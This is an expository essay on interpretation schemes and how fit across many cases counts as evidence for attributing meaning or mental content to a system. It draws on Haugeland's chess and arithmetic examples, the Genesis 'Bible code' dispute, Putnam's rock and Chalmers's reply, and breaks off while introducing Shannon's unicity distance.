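# Interpretation schemes and the evidence for attributing mental content to a system

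## What an interpretation scheme is and why its evidence is disputed

An interpretation scheme is a systematic rule for assigning meanings to a system's marks, inner states or behaviour. Suppose an operator types rows of signs that nobody recognises into a machine, which prints other rows in reply. One observer thinks the printout is noise. Another thinks the machine is playing chess, and offers a table in which one sign stands for a knight, another for a bishop, and certain pairs of signs for squares of the board. The shapes of the signs cannot show which observer is right, because any shape could stand for anything. The second observer needs other evidence, and psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such evidence exists.

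People read one another in a similar way. To explain why a chess player moved her queen, a spectator might say that she believed the queen was under attack and wanted to save it. The spectator assigns the belief and the wish based on what the player did, because nobody can see them. *Semantic engines*, the philosopher John Haugeland's (1981) introduction to the ideas behind cognitive science, treated the two problems together, using a chess-playing machine.

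### Tokens, rules and meanings

A *token* is a mark or state of a system that an observer can identify by its form, without regard to meaning. A carved pawn and the letter K on a printout are both tokens. The only aspects of form that count are those that make a difference under the rules. In an ornate chess set, each pawn may be a different figurine, but all are tokens of one type because the rules allow them the same moves.

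A *formal system* consists of tokens, a starting position, and rules that fix which moves are legal in which positions. Haugeland's simplest example is peg solitaire, in which the player jumps one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole, removes the peg underneath, and tries to finish with a single peg in the centre. The weather and the colour and price of the pegs make no difference to the game. A peg is always definitely in a hole or out of it, and a player can check in a finite number of steps whether a move is legal. Haugeland calls a system with these properties digital. Two games made of different materials can therefore be the same game. In another of his examples, the player has two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, each with a letter and a numeral, and switches dominoes between baskets in threes. This puzzle looks nothing like solitaire, but each domino corresponds to a hole on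 the board, and the basket it lies in corresponds to the hole's being full or empty, so every legal switch matches a legal jump.

That match pairs one game with another but gives neither a subject matter, so two more terms are needed. The *syntax* of a system is its purely formal side. For example, a rule of school algebra lets a person cancel the same added term from both sides of an equation, and someone who had never heard of numbers could apply it by looking at the shapes of the symbols. *Semantics* concerns what tokens mean and, as a result, whether they are true. It is a semantic fact that "+" stands for addition, and another that "2 + 2 = 5" is false.

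An *interpretation scheme* supplies the semantics. Haugeland calls it an "interpretation" and defines it as a "regular, systematic specification of what all the tokens of a system mean". The observer's table of knights, bishops and squares is an example. Because the specification must be systematic and cover all the tokens, a reading made up for this morning's printout would not qualify if it left open how to read this afternoon's.

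*Mental content* is what a belief, goal or other mental state is about. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) gives the example of a belief about icebergs, which is about something, while an iceberg itself is not. A chess player's belief that her queen is under attack is about the queen and the threat to it. Things other than mental states can also be about something, as a book or a film can be about Paris. A scheme can therefore assign meanings without assigning any mental content. For example, someone can claim that a printed sign means "knight to f3" without claiming that the machine believes anything about knights.

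Haugeland uses logic to explain how a machine whose parts work on form alone could have anything to do with meanings. Suppose that certain tokens, read by some scheme, make true claims, and that the rules are truth-preserving, which means that applying them to true tokens produces only more true tokens. A device that starts from those tokens and follows the rules mechanically will then print only truths. Haugeland calls such a device a *semantic engine*, a term he borrows from Dennett. An investigator who takes one apart should not expect to find a component that handles meaning, so the evidence for a scheme has to lie in how the tokens, on that reading, fit with one another and with the things they are supposed to be about.

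### Marks, behaviour and inner states

Schemes differ in what they interpret, and this affects what would count as evidence for them. An observer of a chess computer can interpret the marks it prints as moves. She can interpret its outward behaviour, the whole run of moves, as an attempt to win or to save a piece. Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent, is a scheme for behaviour. She can also open the machine and interpret its inner states, for instance by reading a stored number as the value of a queen.

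These readings can differ. The computer scientist John McCarthy gives an example in his 1987 review of Haugeland's book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Arthur Samuel had written checkers programs that scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as the number of kings and control of the centre. The programs learned the weights by replaying master games and adjusting until they predicted the moves that experts considered good. In McCarthy's example, a king holds two enemy men against the edge of the board, so that neither can advance without being lost. The side with the trapped men needs to free them in time. Once both sides have turned their remaining men into kings, that side will be one piece short on the rest of the board, and its opponent can force exchanges and win. McCarthy writes that Samuel's program "would like" to advance the two men (the quotation marks are his).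 But the learned weights give the advance a low priority, and the loss may be thirty moves ahead, too far for the program's search to reach.

A careful observer who watched only the moves might conclude that the program had no interest in the trapped men. An equally careful observer who read the weights would find a slight preference for advancing them and, probably, nothing that corresponds to the danger.

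### Why explaining by beliefs looks too easy, and doing without them too hard

Behaviourists, the psychologists who held that their science should deal only with observable behaviour, start from the fact that nobody can observe a thought. Electrons and distant galaxies are hard to observe because of their size or distance, but the worry about thoughts, as Haugeland puts it, is that nobody knows what observing one objectively would even be like. That leaves behaviour (including physiological events) as the only data, and any claim about thoughts is a guess about what lies between stimulus and response.

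The guesses are too easy to make. Suppose a player gives up her queen for a pawn. She may have seen a forced mate, overlooked the recapture, wanted to lose quickly, or believed that her bishop was guarding the square. Each explanation combines a belief and a desire that would lead to the move, and more are easy to invent. The behaviourist concludes that without an independent check on which explanation is right, it is disreputable to accept any of them, even tentatively.

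Mentalists, who explain behaviour by what goes on in the mind, reply that doing without such explanations is too hard. They hold that nobody can even describe the subtler regularities in behaviour in purely behavioural terms, let alone explain them. Chess gives them a fairly strong case. A player can defend a pawn by lifting a wooden horse, by clicking on a screen or by calling out "knight to f3", and these motions have almost nothing physical in common. They are grouped together only because they defend the pawn, and describing them that way already assumes a game and a threat. Whether it also assumes a belief is less clear, since a behaviourist could accept the rules of chess as a way to keep track of moves without attributing beliefs to the player. Haugeland thinks this difficulty is why behaviourists accounted only for rather mechanical phenomena, though he adds in a note that this did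 not make their accounts worthless.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad makes a different objection, which he credits to the psychologist Donald Hebb: behaviourism takes for granted the capacities that psychology ought to explain. An account of how a person can play chess must describe what happens inside the person, although Harnad agrees with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that the account need not be physiological. Such an account is hard to give. According to *Introduction: The mind as computer*, a person may correctly infer that a bodily movement has a mental cause and still have no idea what that cause is like. Similarly, an early chemist could see that substances combine without knowing how, and might imagine that atoms stick together like burrs.

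### The chess machine as a way out

Haugeland proposes looking at an uncontroversial case, the chess computer. It has no immaterial soul, yet people explain its moves by citing its reasoning. It follows the rules of the game and chooses moves by heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "never trade your queen for a pawn". It needs heuristics because searching every possibility is infeasible. An average position offers 30 to 35 legal moves, so there are about a thousand combinations for each pair of moves by the two sides, and some $10^{120}$ possibilities in a forty-move game.

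This case bears on the behaviourist's objection in two ways. First, Haugeland observes that it is far from easy to work out internal processes that would consistently lead to the machine's moves. An explanation of one move is easy to make up, but it is hard to find one that yields the machine's actual choice from thirty-odd legal moves, turn after turn. Second, he adds that each time such a machine moves, there seems to be a determinate right answer about which reasoning led to the move.

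His general standard for interpretation works the same way. To interpret an automatic formal system (a machine that manipulates its own tokens by rule) is to find a reading on which its outputs consistently make reasonable sense, given its earlier inputs and its other outputs. In arithmetic it is enough that the outputs come out true, as with a machine whose strings look random until one table of substitutions turns them all into correct equations. Elsewhere the standard takes in a good deal more:

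- The system should draw obvious consequences from what it has already accepted, and tend to remove conflicts among its tokens.
- Its reports should match its surroundings. If a certain token regularly appears when a rabbit runs past, a scheme that reads the token as announcing a flaming giraffe is probably defective.
- Its replies should bear on the question. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a system that answers "Chicago" is wrong but intelligible, and makes more sense than one that replies with an irrelevant truth about sums.
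- Its promises, offers and commands should mostly be ones that it is in a position to make. Offering to sell the planet Mars is a lapse.

A few lapses only make a system look foolish, but when lapses become wholesale, the outputs no longer make sense under the scheme, and the scheme has failed. A scheme is therefore an empirical claim about the whole pattern of conduct, including conduct its proposer has not yet seen, and the next output may count against it. The behaviourist is right that one can invent a motive for any single action, but once fixed, that motive also has consequences for other actions.

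Haugeland concedes that he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of what making sense is, and he doubts that a precise definition is possible. The difficulty is easy to miss in chess, because the rules fix exactly which moves are legal and which positions are checkmate. But even in chess, a poor move is ambiguous evidence. A machine can follow its heuristics without error and still lose its queen because the heuristics are weak, so an interpreter has to decide whether a blunder counts against her scheme or only against the machine's skill.

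Haugeland's passing remark that there is a determinate right answer needs more care than he gives it. Somebody wrote down the procedure an ordinary chess program follows and can look it up, but for a brain or a machine of unknown origin, the existence of such an answer is part of what the behaviourist disputes. Haugeland also argues later in the essay that one physical object can be many machines at once. It can be a shuffler of ones and zeros at one level of description and a chess player at another, with no single answer to which it really is. Any right answer about the machine's reasoning therefore applies at a particular level, and the interpreter has to specify that level before anyone can test her claim.

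### The argument in Haugeland's other work

Haugeland had made a more general case three years earlier in *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978), which examined the position that intelligent behaviour should be explained by internal cognitive processes, meaning rational thought in a very broad sense. He held that cognitivist explanations deal with states that are "interpreted", that is, regarded as meaningful or representational, and are not basically concerned with quantitative laws of the kind found in mathematical physics. He maintained that such a study of the mind can still be rigorous and empirical. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, cites the 1978 paper for the contrast between computational explanations and causal laws. A causal law describes how a system passes from state to state, while a computational explanation accounts for a capacity, often under a description,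 such as "the system plays chess", that is already an interpretation.

McCarthy (1978) replied at once in *Comments on John Haugeland's "The Nature and Plausibility of Cognitivism"*, distinguishing two versions of the view in a way that bears directly on what a test of behavior can establish. "Competence cognitivism" holds that a system's output relates to its input as the conclusion of a deduction relates to its premises. "Performance cognitivism" adds that the mechanism inside the system carries out a deduction. A chess player who recaptures a piece instantly has made a move that follows from sensible premises, whether or not she deduced it. If critics show that the brain gets some results too fast for deduction, their evidence counts against the performance version but not the competence version. McCarthy accepted the performance version for some mental phenomena and the competence version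 for many more. He also admitted that it is unclear, even for machines, when a mechanism counts as cognitive, since some kinds of pattern matching are closer to deduction than others.

He also conjectured that a person can manipulate symbols by learned rules without understanding them, because she doesn't translate them into the "internal language" in which she combines them freely with other information. The outward sign is that she fails to draw conclusions that seem obvious to those who do understand. For example, a chess novice might copy out moves in perfect notation and not notice that the last one was checkmate.

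*Semantic engines* opened the anthology *Mind Design*, which also reprinted the 1978 paper. A later edition, *Mind Design III*, still includes an essay by Haugeland, alongside one by Dennett on the intentional strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), written for non-specialists, Haugeland characterises reasoning, on the computational model, as the manipulation of meaningful symbols according to rational rules. If that is right, nobody can describe a machine as reasoning without first interpreting its symbols. McCarthy reviewed the book and found its central idea essentially correct, but complained that it left out mathematical logic and gave little picture of AI as a research activity. He also understood AI to rest on the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, rather than the theory that intelligence is computation. How far human intelligence works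 that way was, in his view, for psychologists and physiologists to find out.

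## Gratuitous interpretations and how they are made

A gratuitous interpretation is one that fits only because its proposer chooses or adjusts the assignments to suit each case. One way to recognise it is to ask what she would have done if the system had behaved differently. If she could have read any other printout as a game of chess just as easily, the fact that this one can be read as a game is no evidence about the machine.

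A gratuitous reading lacks support, though it may still happen to be true. A spectator who makes up a reason for every move in a tournament will sometimes guess the player's actual reason without any grounds for it. A reading can also be false without being gratuitous. One row from Haugeland's machine with the random-looking strings is "= 5 = 1 ÷". Under one table of substitutions, "=" stands for nine, "5" for division, "1" for equality and "÷" for eight, so the row reads "9 ÷ 9 = 8". Under another table it reads "1 + 1 = 2". Each table gives every sign one fixed meaning. The first table makes all the sample rows false, and it can fail in this way only because its proposer may not change it from row to row.

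Gratuitous readings differ from vague ones and from unproven ones. Someone who says that the printout "expresses a conflict" is being vague, because she gives the same reading every time and it rules out almost nothing. A gratuitous reading can be as precise as "knight to f3", but its proposer chooses that move only after seeing which one she needs. An unproven reading is one that nobody has tested. If an observer writes out a full table on Monday and the machine next prints on Tuesday, her table is unproven until then, and Tuesday's rows can refute it.

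A reading is not gratuitous merely because nobody intended the marks to mean anything. In *Against Confusion*, an essay on literary theory, the AI researcher Hobbs (1988) compares a program that prints random English words with a pocket calculator. Reading a poem into the random words is a kind of play, like seeing a dog in a cloud, and no sensible person would believe a claim because the program printed it. The calculator has no intentions either, but when Hobbs types in 1129.35 − 959.47 and reads the answer as 169.88, he is willing to enter that number on his tax return and sign the form. He reads the digits by the same rules he would use if a person had typed them.

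### Three ways to make one

The quickest way to make a gratuitous interpretation is to choose the meaning of each mark after seeing it. Suppose a machine prints WUG, DAX and PIB. An observer who hopes for a chess game writes a table in which WUG means "pawn to e4", DAX "pawn to e5" and PIB "knight to f3". Those moves are legal in that order, but she could have chosen the first three moves of any other opening. As long as no mark repeats, she can read a string of marks as any game of the same length. Her table can first fail when the machine prints WUG again. It is now Black's turn, and Black has no legal pawn move to e4, so the table fails. She can continue the game by announcing that this second WUG means "knight to c6", but then the table no longer determines what a mark means.

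A second method is to keep the table and add an exception whenever the reading fails. Someone who wants to keep the first arithmetic table could repair "9 ÷ 9 = 8" by declaring that "÷" means one when it ends a row. Another of Haugeland's rows, "= ÷ 3 - 1 - 8", then reads "98 − 6 = 62". If she declares that "-" means nine directly after the symbol read as equals, the row becomes "98 − 6 = 92". The next row reads "2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9" and needs further repairs. Her exceptions are general enough to apply to later rows too, and they may fail there. She can then add exceptions to the exceptions, but the list grows about as fast as the printout.

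A complicated rule of interpretation can look like an ad hoc patch without being one. In the old English notation for chess, "K4" names one square when White moves and a different square when Black moves, because each side counts from its own edge of the board. This rule covers every square and every game, and anyone who knows it can say in advance which square the next "K4" will name.

A third method, used for behaviour, is to invent a belief and a desire that together explain an act, then invent a new pair for the next act. Behaviourists have this method in mind when they complain that motives are too easy to make up. Suppose a chess player opens by pushing the pawn in front of her rook two squares. The interpreter says she wanted to bring the rook out early and thought it would be safe. When she moves a knight out and straight back, the interpreter says she wanted to pass the turn and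 believed that any advance would weaken her position. Each pair makes its own act look reasonable, but together they give the player aims that change every turn just as the explanations require.

The act by itself determines only the combination. Hobbs similarly compares interpreting a text to multiplication. A reading depends on both the text and the beliefs the interpreter brings to it, just as a product depends on two numbers, so an interpreter should present those beliefs along with the reading. Someone who knows only that a product is 12 can choose one factor freely and adjust the other to fit, unless she has to use the same factor in the next multiplication. Hobbs also speculates, in a footnote, that the "gratuitous attribution" of humanlike agency lies behind polytheism, hero worship and conspiracy theories.

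### The Bible code

These crude examples would fool few readers, but the same freedom can enter a study that looks strict. *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994) reported statistical evidence, at a significance level of 0.00002, that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden pairs of related words. That figure came from word pairs about rabbis who lived long after the text was written.

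To find an equidistant letter sequence, a reader starts at some letter and takes every tenth letter after it, or every fiftieth, ignoring spaces. Some of the results spell words. Both sides in the dispute accept that any long text contains such words. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) show that "mail" and "bombs" appear close together in the manifesto of the "Unabomber", Ted Kaczynski, when it is laid out in rows of 158 letters. Witztum and colleagues therefore asked the narrower question of whether related words lie closer together in Genesis than would be expected by chance.

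They took famous rabbis from an encyclopedia and paired each man's names with the day and month of his birth or death, which are written with letters in Hebrew. Their first list had 34 men whose entries ran to at least three columns. To avoid appearing to have fitted the test to the data, they ran the published test on a second list of 32 men whose entries ran from one and a half to three columns. They stated that they had defined their measure of distance before choosing any sample and had never changed it.

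The test compared the true list of rabbis and dates with 999,999 lists in which a computer had shuffled the dates at random, using four measures of overall closeness. On the most favourable measure, only three shuffled lists did better than the true one, which ranked fourth in a million. Multiplying that proportion by four, to allow for the four measures, gives a probability of 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. The same test on six control texts, including Isaiah, the opening of a Hebrew *War and Peace* and scrambled versions of Genesis, produced no significant result.

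McKay and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of names. A writer can refer to one American president as John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy or JFK, and rabbinical literature has even more nicknames, acronyms and variant spellings. The 1994 study used between one and eleven names for each rabbi, far fewer than half of those available. The bibliographer S. Z. Havlin drew up the list, and he later acknowledged that he had used his discretion and might decide some cases differently a second time. The result was very sensitive to such decisions. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most changed the figure from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30, and a single name out of 102 accounted for a factor of ten.

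Bar-Natan and McKay made their own list to test whether this freedom was enough to produce the result. They kept 83 of the names, deleted 20 and added 29, often just replacing one valid spelling with another. The new list gave a significance level of one in a million in the first 78,064 letters of the Hebrew *War and Peace*, a stretch as long as Genesis, but nothing of interest in Genesis itself. The biblical scholar Menachem Cohen found "no essential difference" in quality between the two lists, and a rabbi who inspected both called them "equally appalling".

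Witztum objected that the new list broke rules that had governed the original. McKay and colleagues replied that most of those rules first appeared in a letter Havlin wrote nine or ten years after the lists, so nobody can tell whether they guided his choices or only rationalise them. This reply applies to interpretation generally. McKay and colleagues also complained that the original authors had not followed the rules consistently.

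The *War and Peace* list shows that there was enough freedom to produce such a result, but not that anyone exploited it, so the critics needed other evidence for that. They changed small features of the original study one at a time, such as the date forms and details of the distance measure, and found that only a small fraction of the changes made the result stronger. The study had used three ways of writing a date, all of which worked well on at least one of the two lists, while five others that Hebrew allows failed on both. The critics do not accuse the researchers of trying all these variants, since names selected because they do well with one distance measure will tend to do worse with another, even if nobody tried the other. McKay and colleagues call the unknown process "tuning" and do not speculate about how it happened or quantify the strength of this evidence.

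The attempts to repeat the study are easier to judge. Simcha Emanuel, a historian at Tel Aviv University, compiled names for the same 32 rabbis without seeing the original list. The best of the four measures placed the true matching about 23 per cent of the way down the ranking, which could easily happen by chance. For a new set of 26 rabbis, the figure was 40 per cent. To repeat the study more closely, Emanuel studied the original list and followed its practices, which gave 25 per cent. After the critics pointed out some remaining differences of style, he revised his names, and the overall significance level was 0.066, still unremarkable. Of the seven further experiments the original authors reported, only the one on women's names failed, and it was the only one whose design left them no choices. Bar-Natan, McKay and Sternberg, in *On the Witztum-Rips-Rosenberg Sample of Nations*, examined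 a later sample based on the names of nations and again found that almost every variation did worse than the original.

Witztum and colleagues took sensible precautions, including a second sample and a measure that they said they had fixed beforehand. But they left open what would count as a rabbi's name, so choosing each name involved a small decision about what to look for in the letters.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

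Havlin at least had to choose from names that people had used. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a mapping with no such limit. His target was computational functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right abstract program. He claimed to prove that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton. An automaton of this kind has a finite set of states and a rule that says which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and replies to it. With a rock as the system, it goes like this:

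1. Choose an automaton and a period of time. Putnam's example switches back and forth between two states, A and B, and the period runs from 12:00 to 12:07. In seven one-minute steps the automaton goes through the sequence ABABABA.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam argues for this on the ground that radiation from natural clocks, electromagnetic and gravitational, keeps reaching every such object.
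3. Let $s_1$ be the set of all the physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on to $s_7$. By the previous step, no two of these sets overlap.
4. Define a physical state $a$ as "being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$", and a physical state $b$ as "being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$".
5. Map $a$ to A and $b$ to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through $abababa$, which matches the automaton at every step.

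The same argument works with other objects and other automata. If A means "White to move" and B means "Black to move", the rock's states have alternated turns correctly for seven minutes. With a longer period and more sets, someone could map the rock onto every position of a famous game. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. Putnam therefore concluded that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

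The philosopher John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990, in much less detail. He held that a physical system computes only relative to an observer who describes it that way. He suggested that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Many theorists have drawn a more moderate conclusion. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan describes an adding device by a mapping from its physical states to numbers, such that the states for two numbers cause it to enter the state for their sum. She observes that mappings are easy to find, so theorists usually look for a stronger relation between a state and what it represents, perhaps a causal or an evolutionary one.

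### Transitions that did not occur

Chalmers's objection concerns what the rock would have done. An automaton is a set of rules about which states follow which, and a system implements it only if the corresponding conditionals hold: for every formal transition from P to Q, if the system were in a state that maps to P, this would cause it to move into a state that maps to Q. This must be true however the system got into the first state, and even for transitions that never occur. Chalmers doesn't rely on the natural complaint that $a$ and $b$ are collections of unrelated physical states rather than proper ones, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

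Putnam's rock fails in two ways. The transitions it made were unreliable, because slightly different weather at 12:03 could have put it in a state outside all seven sets. And if the automaton has further states that this run never reached, the mapping assigns nothing to them. Putnam has matched the rock only to what Chalmers calls a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it goes through on a single run. In the chess version, the rock matches the record of moves in the famous game, but the mapping doesn't specify what the reply would have been if White had played a different fifth move.

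Chalmers then weakens his own objection. Suppose the object contains a clock, which runs through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. Scratches on a rock could serve as a dial. We can map the clock's states with the dial at 1 onto the automaton's actual run. We can then map the clock's states with the dial at 2 onto a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and continue until every state has a place. All the required conditionals then hold, so an object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

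He thinks this shows only that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. Each one goes through a fixed sequence of states, as a wind-up toy can. Inputs let the sequence branch, as when the reply in a chess game depends on the opponent's move. Putnam also argued for a narrower claim about automata with inputs and outputs, that any system with the right outward behaviour implements the automaton, whatever is going on inside. This fails for the same reason as before, because Putnam's construction covers only the inputs that actually arrived.

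But the system again satisfies all the conditionals if we add a dial and a complete record of its inputs, and map each possible record onto the state that the automaton would have reached after those inputs. Chalmers's example is a device that prints zero whatever it receives. With a dial and an input record, it implements an automaton that exhaustively tests each number for primality and then prints zero whatever the result. He finds this "quite counterintuitive" but says that we seem to be stuck with it.

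Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of components and rules determine how the next value of each component depends on the others. A physical system implements it only if separate regions correspond to the separate components and would interact correctly in any combination of states. A chess program that stores the contents of each square in its own place in memory has this sort of structure. If an engineer changed one stored square, the program would calculate for the altered position. A false implementation is still conceivable, but every part would have to carry the history of every other part. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, and after a hundred steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large as at the start. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts even these impossibly large systems as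 implementations. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details to others.

Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar fails for the same reason, since the wall's states almost certainly don't have the transitions that the program requires. Like Haugeland, Chalmers grants that one object can be several machines at once, so an observer may choose which one to talk about. But he holds that whether a given description applies is an objective matter.

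Among later critics, the philosopher Shagrir argues that one system can implement several different automata at once, which might give it several minds if running the right automaton is enough for having one. He counts this against the thesis, while Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs would have two minds. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. Bishop concludes that no functional account can explain feelings and visual experiences. His argument concerns consciousness, and an interpreter of the chess machine can still require more than a trace. Shagrir's point affects her more directly, because even a strict test may allow several schemes for one object, though far fewer than Putnam's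 argument would.

Critics also disagree about which fault in the rock mapping matters most. Petroncini argues in a forum post, *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, that Chalmers's reply misses the more obvious one. Engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as which bits before anyone runs a program, and the assignment stays the same for every program. But nobody can draw up the rock's mapping without already knowing the computation. Another post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers would serve as well as the rock, since the mapping merely lists the steps of the computation.

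Fixing the scheme in advance is necessary, but the clock and dial show that it is not enough. Because a clock is predictable, someone could work out the automaton's whole run today, write the table tonight, and find that the clock matches it tomorrow. The table would pass every test of that run, but the tests would only confirm that the clock keeps time. A scheme must also specify what the system would do on inputs it could have received but did not. The record of inputs meets even this requirement, because its mapping covers every possible input and anyone could state the rule beforehand. But to apply that rule, the interpreter has to run the automaton herself, which means that she tests for primes and the system does not.

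The observer of the chess machine can guard against most of this. Before the next game, she can give someone else her complete table, including what the marks mean in positions that have never come up, and let that person choose the moves to type in. She then cannot choose meanings to fit the replies, or know in advance which replies her table will have to interpret as legal moves.

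## Why a fit across many cases is evidence

An interpreter who hands over her table in advance can't adjust it later, but this helps only if a wrong table would probably fail. That probability depends on how many tables she could have chosen from and how hard each case is to fit. Haugeland's arithmetic machine is simple enough for a reader to work out both.

### Six rows and two tables

The machine prints rows made up of fifteen marks: the ten digits and the signs +, -, ×, ÷ and =. Haugeland calls the untranslated rows "arithmetic salad". His two tables give the fifteen marks the usual fifteen meanings in two unusual orders:

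| Mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | - | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second table | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The machine has printed six rows, which the two tables translate as follows:

| Printed row | By the first table | By the second table |
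|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 - 1 - 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| + 1 - 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 - 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Both tables turn every row into something that looks like an equation. All six equations are false under the first table and true under the second. The first table lists its digits in rising order and the second lists them mostly in falling order, so the two are equally tidy, and tidiness is no reason to prefer the second.

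Suppose the machine prints 7 4 0 1 and pauses. From the shapes alone, nobody could guess what comes next. The row so far reads "9 − 6 =" by the second table, so if one more mark completes it, that mark must be the one for three, which is "×". The row could also run on, as the sixth one did. For example, the marks "÷ 5 =" would complete it as 9 − 6 = 2 + 1. The row reads "1 × 4 =" by the first table, but that table has been wrong every time, so it gives no reason to expect the mark for four.

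Haugeland prefers the second table for three reasons. It is distinctive, because tables that yield truths are rare. It also supports inferences in both directions. Someone who doesn't know 12 × 4 can learn it from the third row, and someone who knows 9 − 6 can predict a mark. The reason he considers most important is that the first table fails his general standard of making sense, because constant falsehood in arithmetic is nonsense.

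This last reason is mostly about what the word "interpretation" means, and an observer who doubts that the printout has anything to do with numbers could accept it without changing her mind. The other two reasons are about the machine, and both depend on few tables making all six rows true. If thousands did, they would imply different marks after "7 4 0 1", and nobody could rely on any one of them. Haugeland calls a table that yields truths "a rare and special discovery", and counting such tables can show how rare they are.

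### Counting the wrong tables

There are 15! (15 × 14 × 13 × … × 1) ways to match fifteen marks one-to-one with fifteen meanings, or about 1.3 trillion. Picking out one of these matchings takes about 40 bits of information, where each bit halves the possibilities.

The first row, "= 5 = 1 ÷", contains four different marks. An interpreter can assign meanings to these four in 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 32,760 ways. Few of them give a true equation. The mark "=" appears twice, so it cannot be the equals sign, and neither can "÷", which comes last. That leaves two possibilities:

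- If "5" means equals, the row has the form *a* = *a* ∘ *b*, where ∘ is one of the four operations. This is true in 9 ways with addition (such as 7 = 7 + 0), 9 with subtraction, 17 with multiplication (*b* is one, or *a* is zero) and 17 with division.
- If "1" means equals, the form is *a* ∘ *a* = *b*. This is true in 4 ways with addition, 9 with subtraction, 2 with multiplication and 8 with division.

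The total is 75 out of 32,760, or one in 437. A table picked at random therefore has one chance in 437 of making the row true, and a true row is worth about 8.8 bits. Suppose for now that each further row is equally selective, and that passing one row makes a wrong table no more likely to pass the next. The expected number of wrong tables then falls quickly:

| Rows checked | Wrong tables expected to remain |
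|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 trillion |
| 1 | 3.0 billion |
| 2 | 6.9 million |
| 3 | 15,700 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.08 |

The general form is

$$\text{expected wrong schemes remaining} = N \times p^n,$$

where $N$ is the number of wrong schemes at the start, $p$ is the probability that a wrong scheme fits one case, and $n$ is the number of cases. The expected number drops below one when $n$ exceeds $\log N / \log(1/p)$, which is 4.6 rows for this machine. For a machine that prints chess moves, legality would take the place of truth and the numbers would be different, but the formula would be the same.

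The formula can also allow for the occasional mistakes that Haugeland tolerates. If a table may get one row in six wrong, the expected number of wrong tables that still fit after six rows is about 0.5. Adding a seventh row, with still only one mistake allowed, lowers that number to about 0.001. An interpreter who allows one mistake therefore needs little more than one extra row to make up for it.

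### The other table that fits

After six rows, the formula gives an expected number of about 0.0002 wrong tables, but there is exactly one. It is Haugeland's second table with the meanings of "0" and "+" swapped, so that "0" means five and "+" means six. With this change, the fourth row reads "10 = 15 − 5" and the fifth reads "6 = 4 + 7 − 5". The other four rows contain neither mark, so their readings stay the same.

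Finding this table and ruling out the rest takes only a little work. Only the mark "1" appears in all six rows, so it must be the equals sign. The first row then has the form *a* ∘ *a* = *b*, which makes "5" an operation. Ten of the other marks stand where only a digit makes sense, so "2", "3" and "4" must be the other operations. An interpreter can then check the few possibilities for "5" and the digits by hand, after which only the two tables remain.

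The estimate went wrong because it treated the tables as unrelated. A table that differs from the right one only in two digits will agree with it on any row without those digits, so for this rival $p$ is 1 in four of the six rows. The swap also passes the fourth row, because "10 = 16 − 6" stays true if any other digit replaces both sixes. It passes the fifth because the two swapped digits add up to eleven and the equation depends only on their sum. The formula therefore works badly for eliminating near-copies of the right table, though it works well for tables that are wrong throughout.

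The other surviving table leads to a different prediction from Haugeland's. Under that table, "7 4 0 1" reads "9 − 5 =", so the next mark should be the one for four, which is "-". An observer who had seen only the six rows could not have known whether to expect "-" or "×". But if the machine prints "×", the row reads "9 − 5 = 3" under the other table, and because that equation is false, the table is ruled out. A thousand more rows without "0" or "+" would not have ruled it out.

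### The length of a message

Code-breakers face the same problem. They have a string of marks and a large stock of possible keys, and they need to know when a sensible reading is the right one. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), worked out roughly how much coded text they need. He called the amount the *unicity distance*: the length of text after which only one key is expected to give a sensible message. For most ordinary ciphers it is approximately

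$$\frac{H(K)}{D},$$

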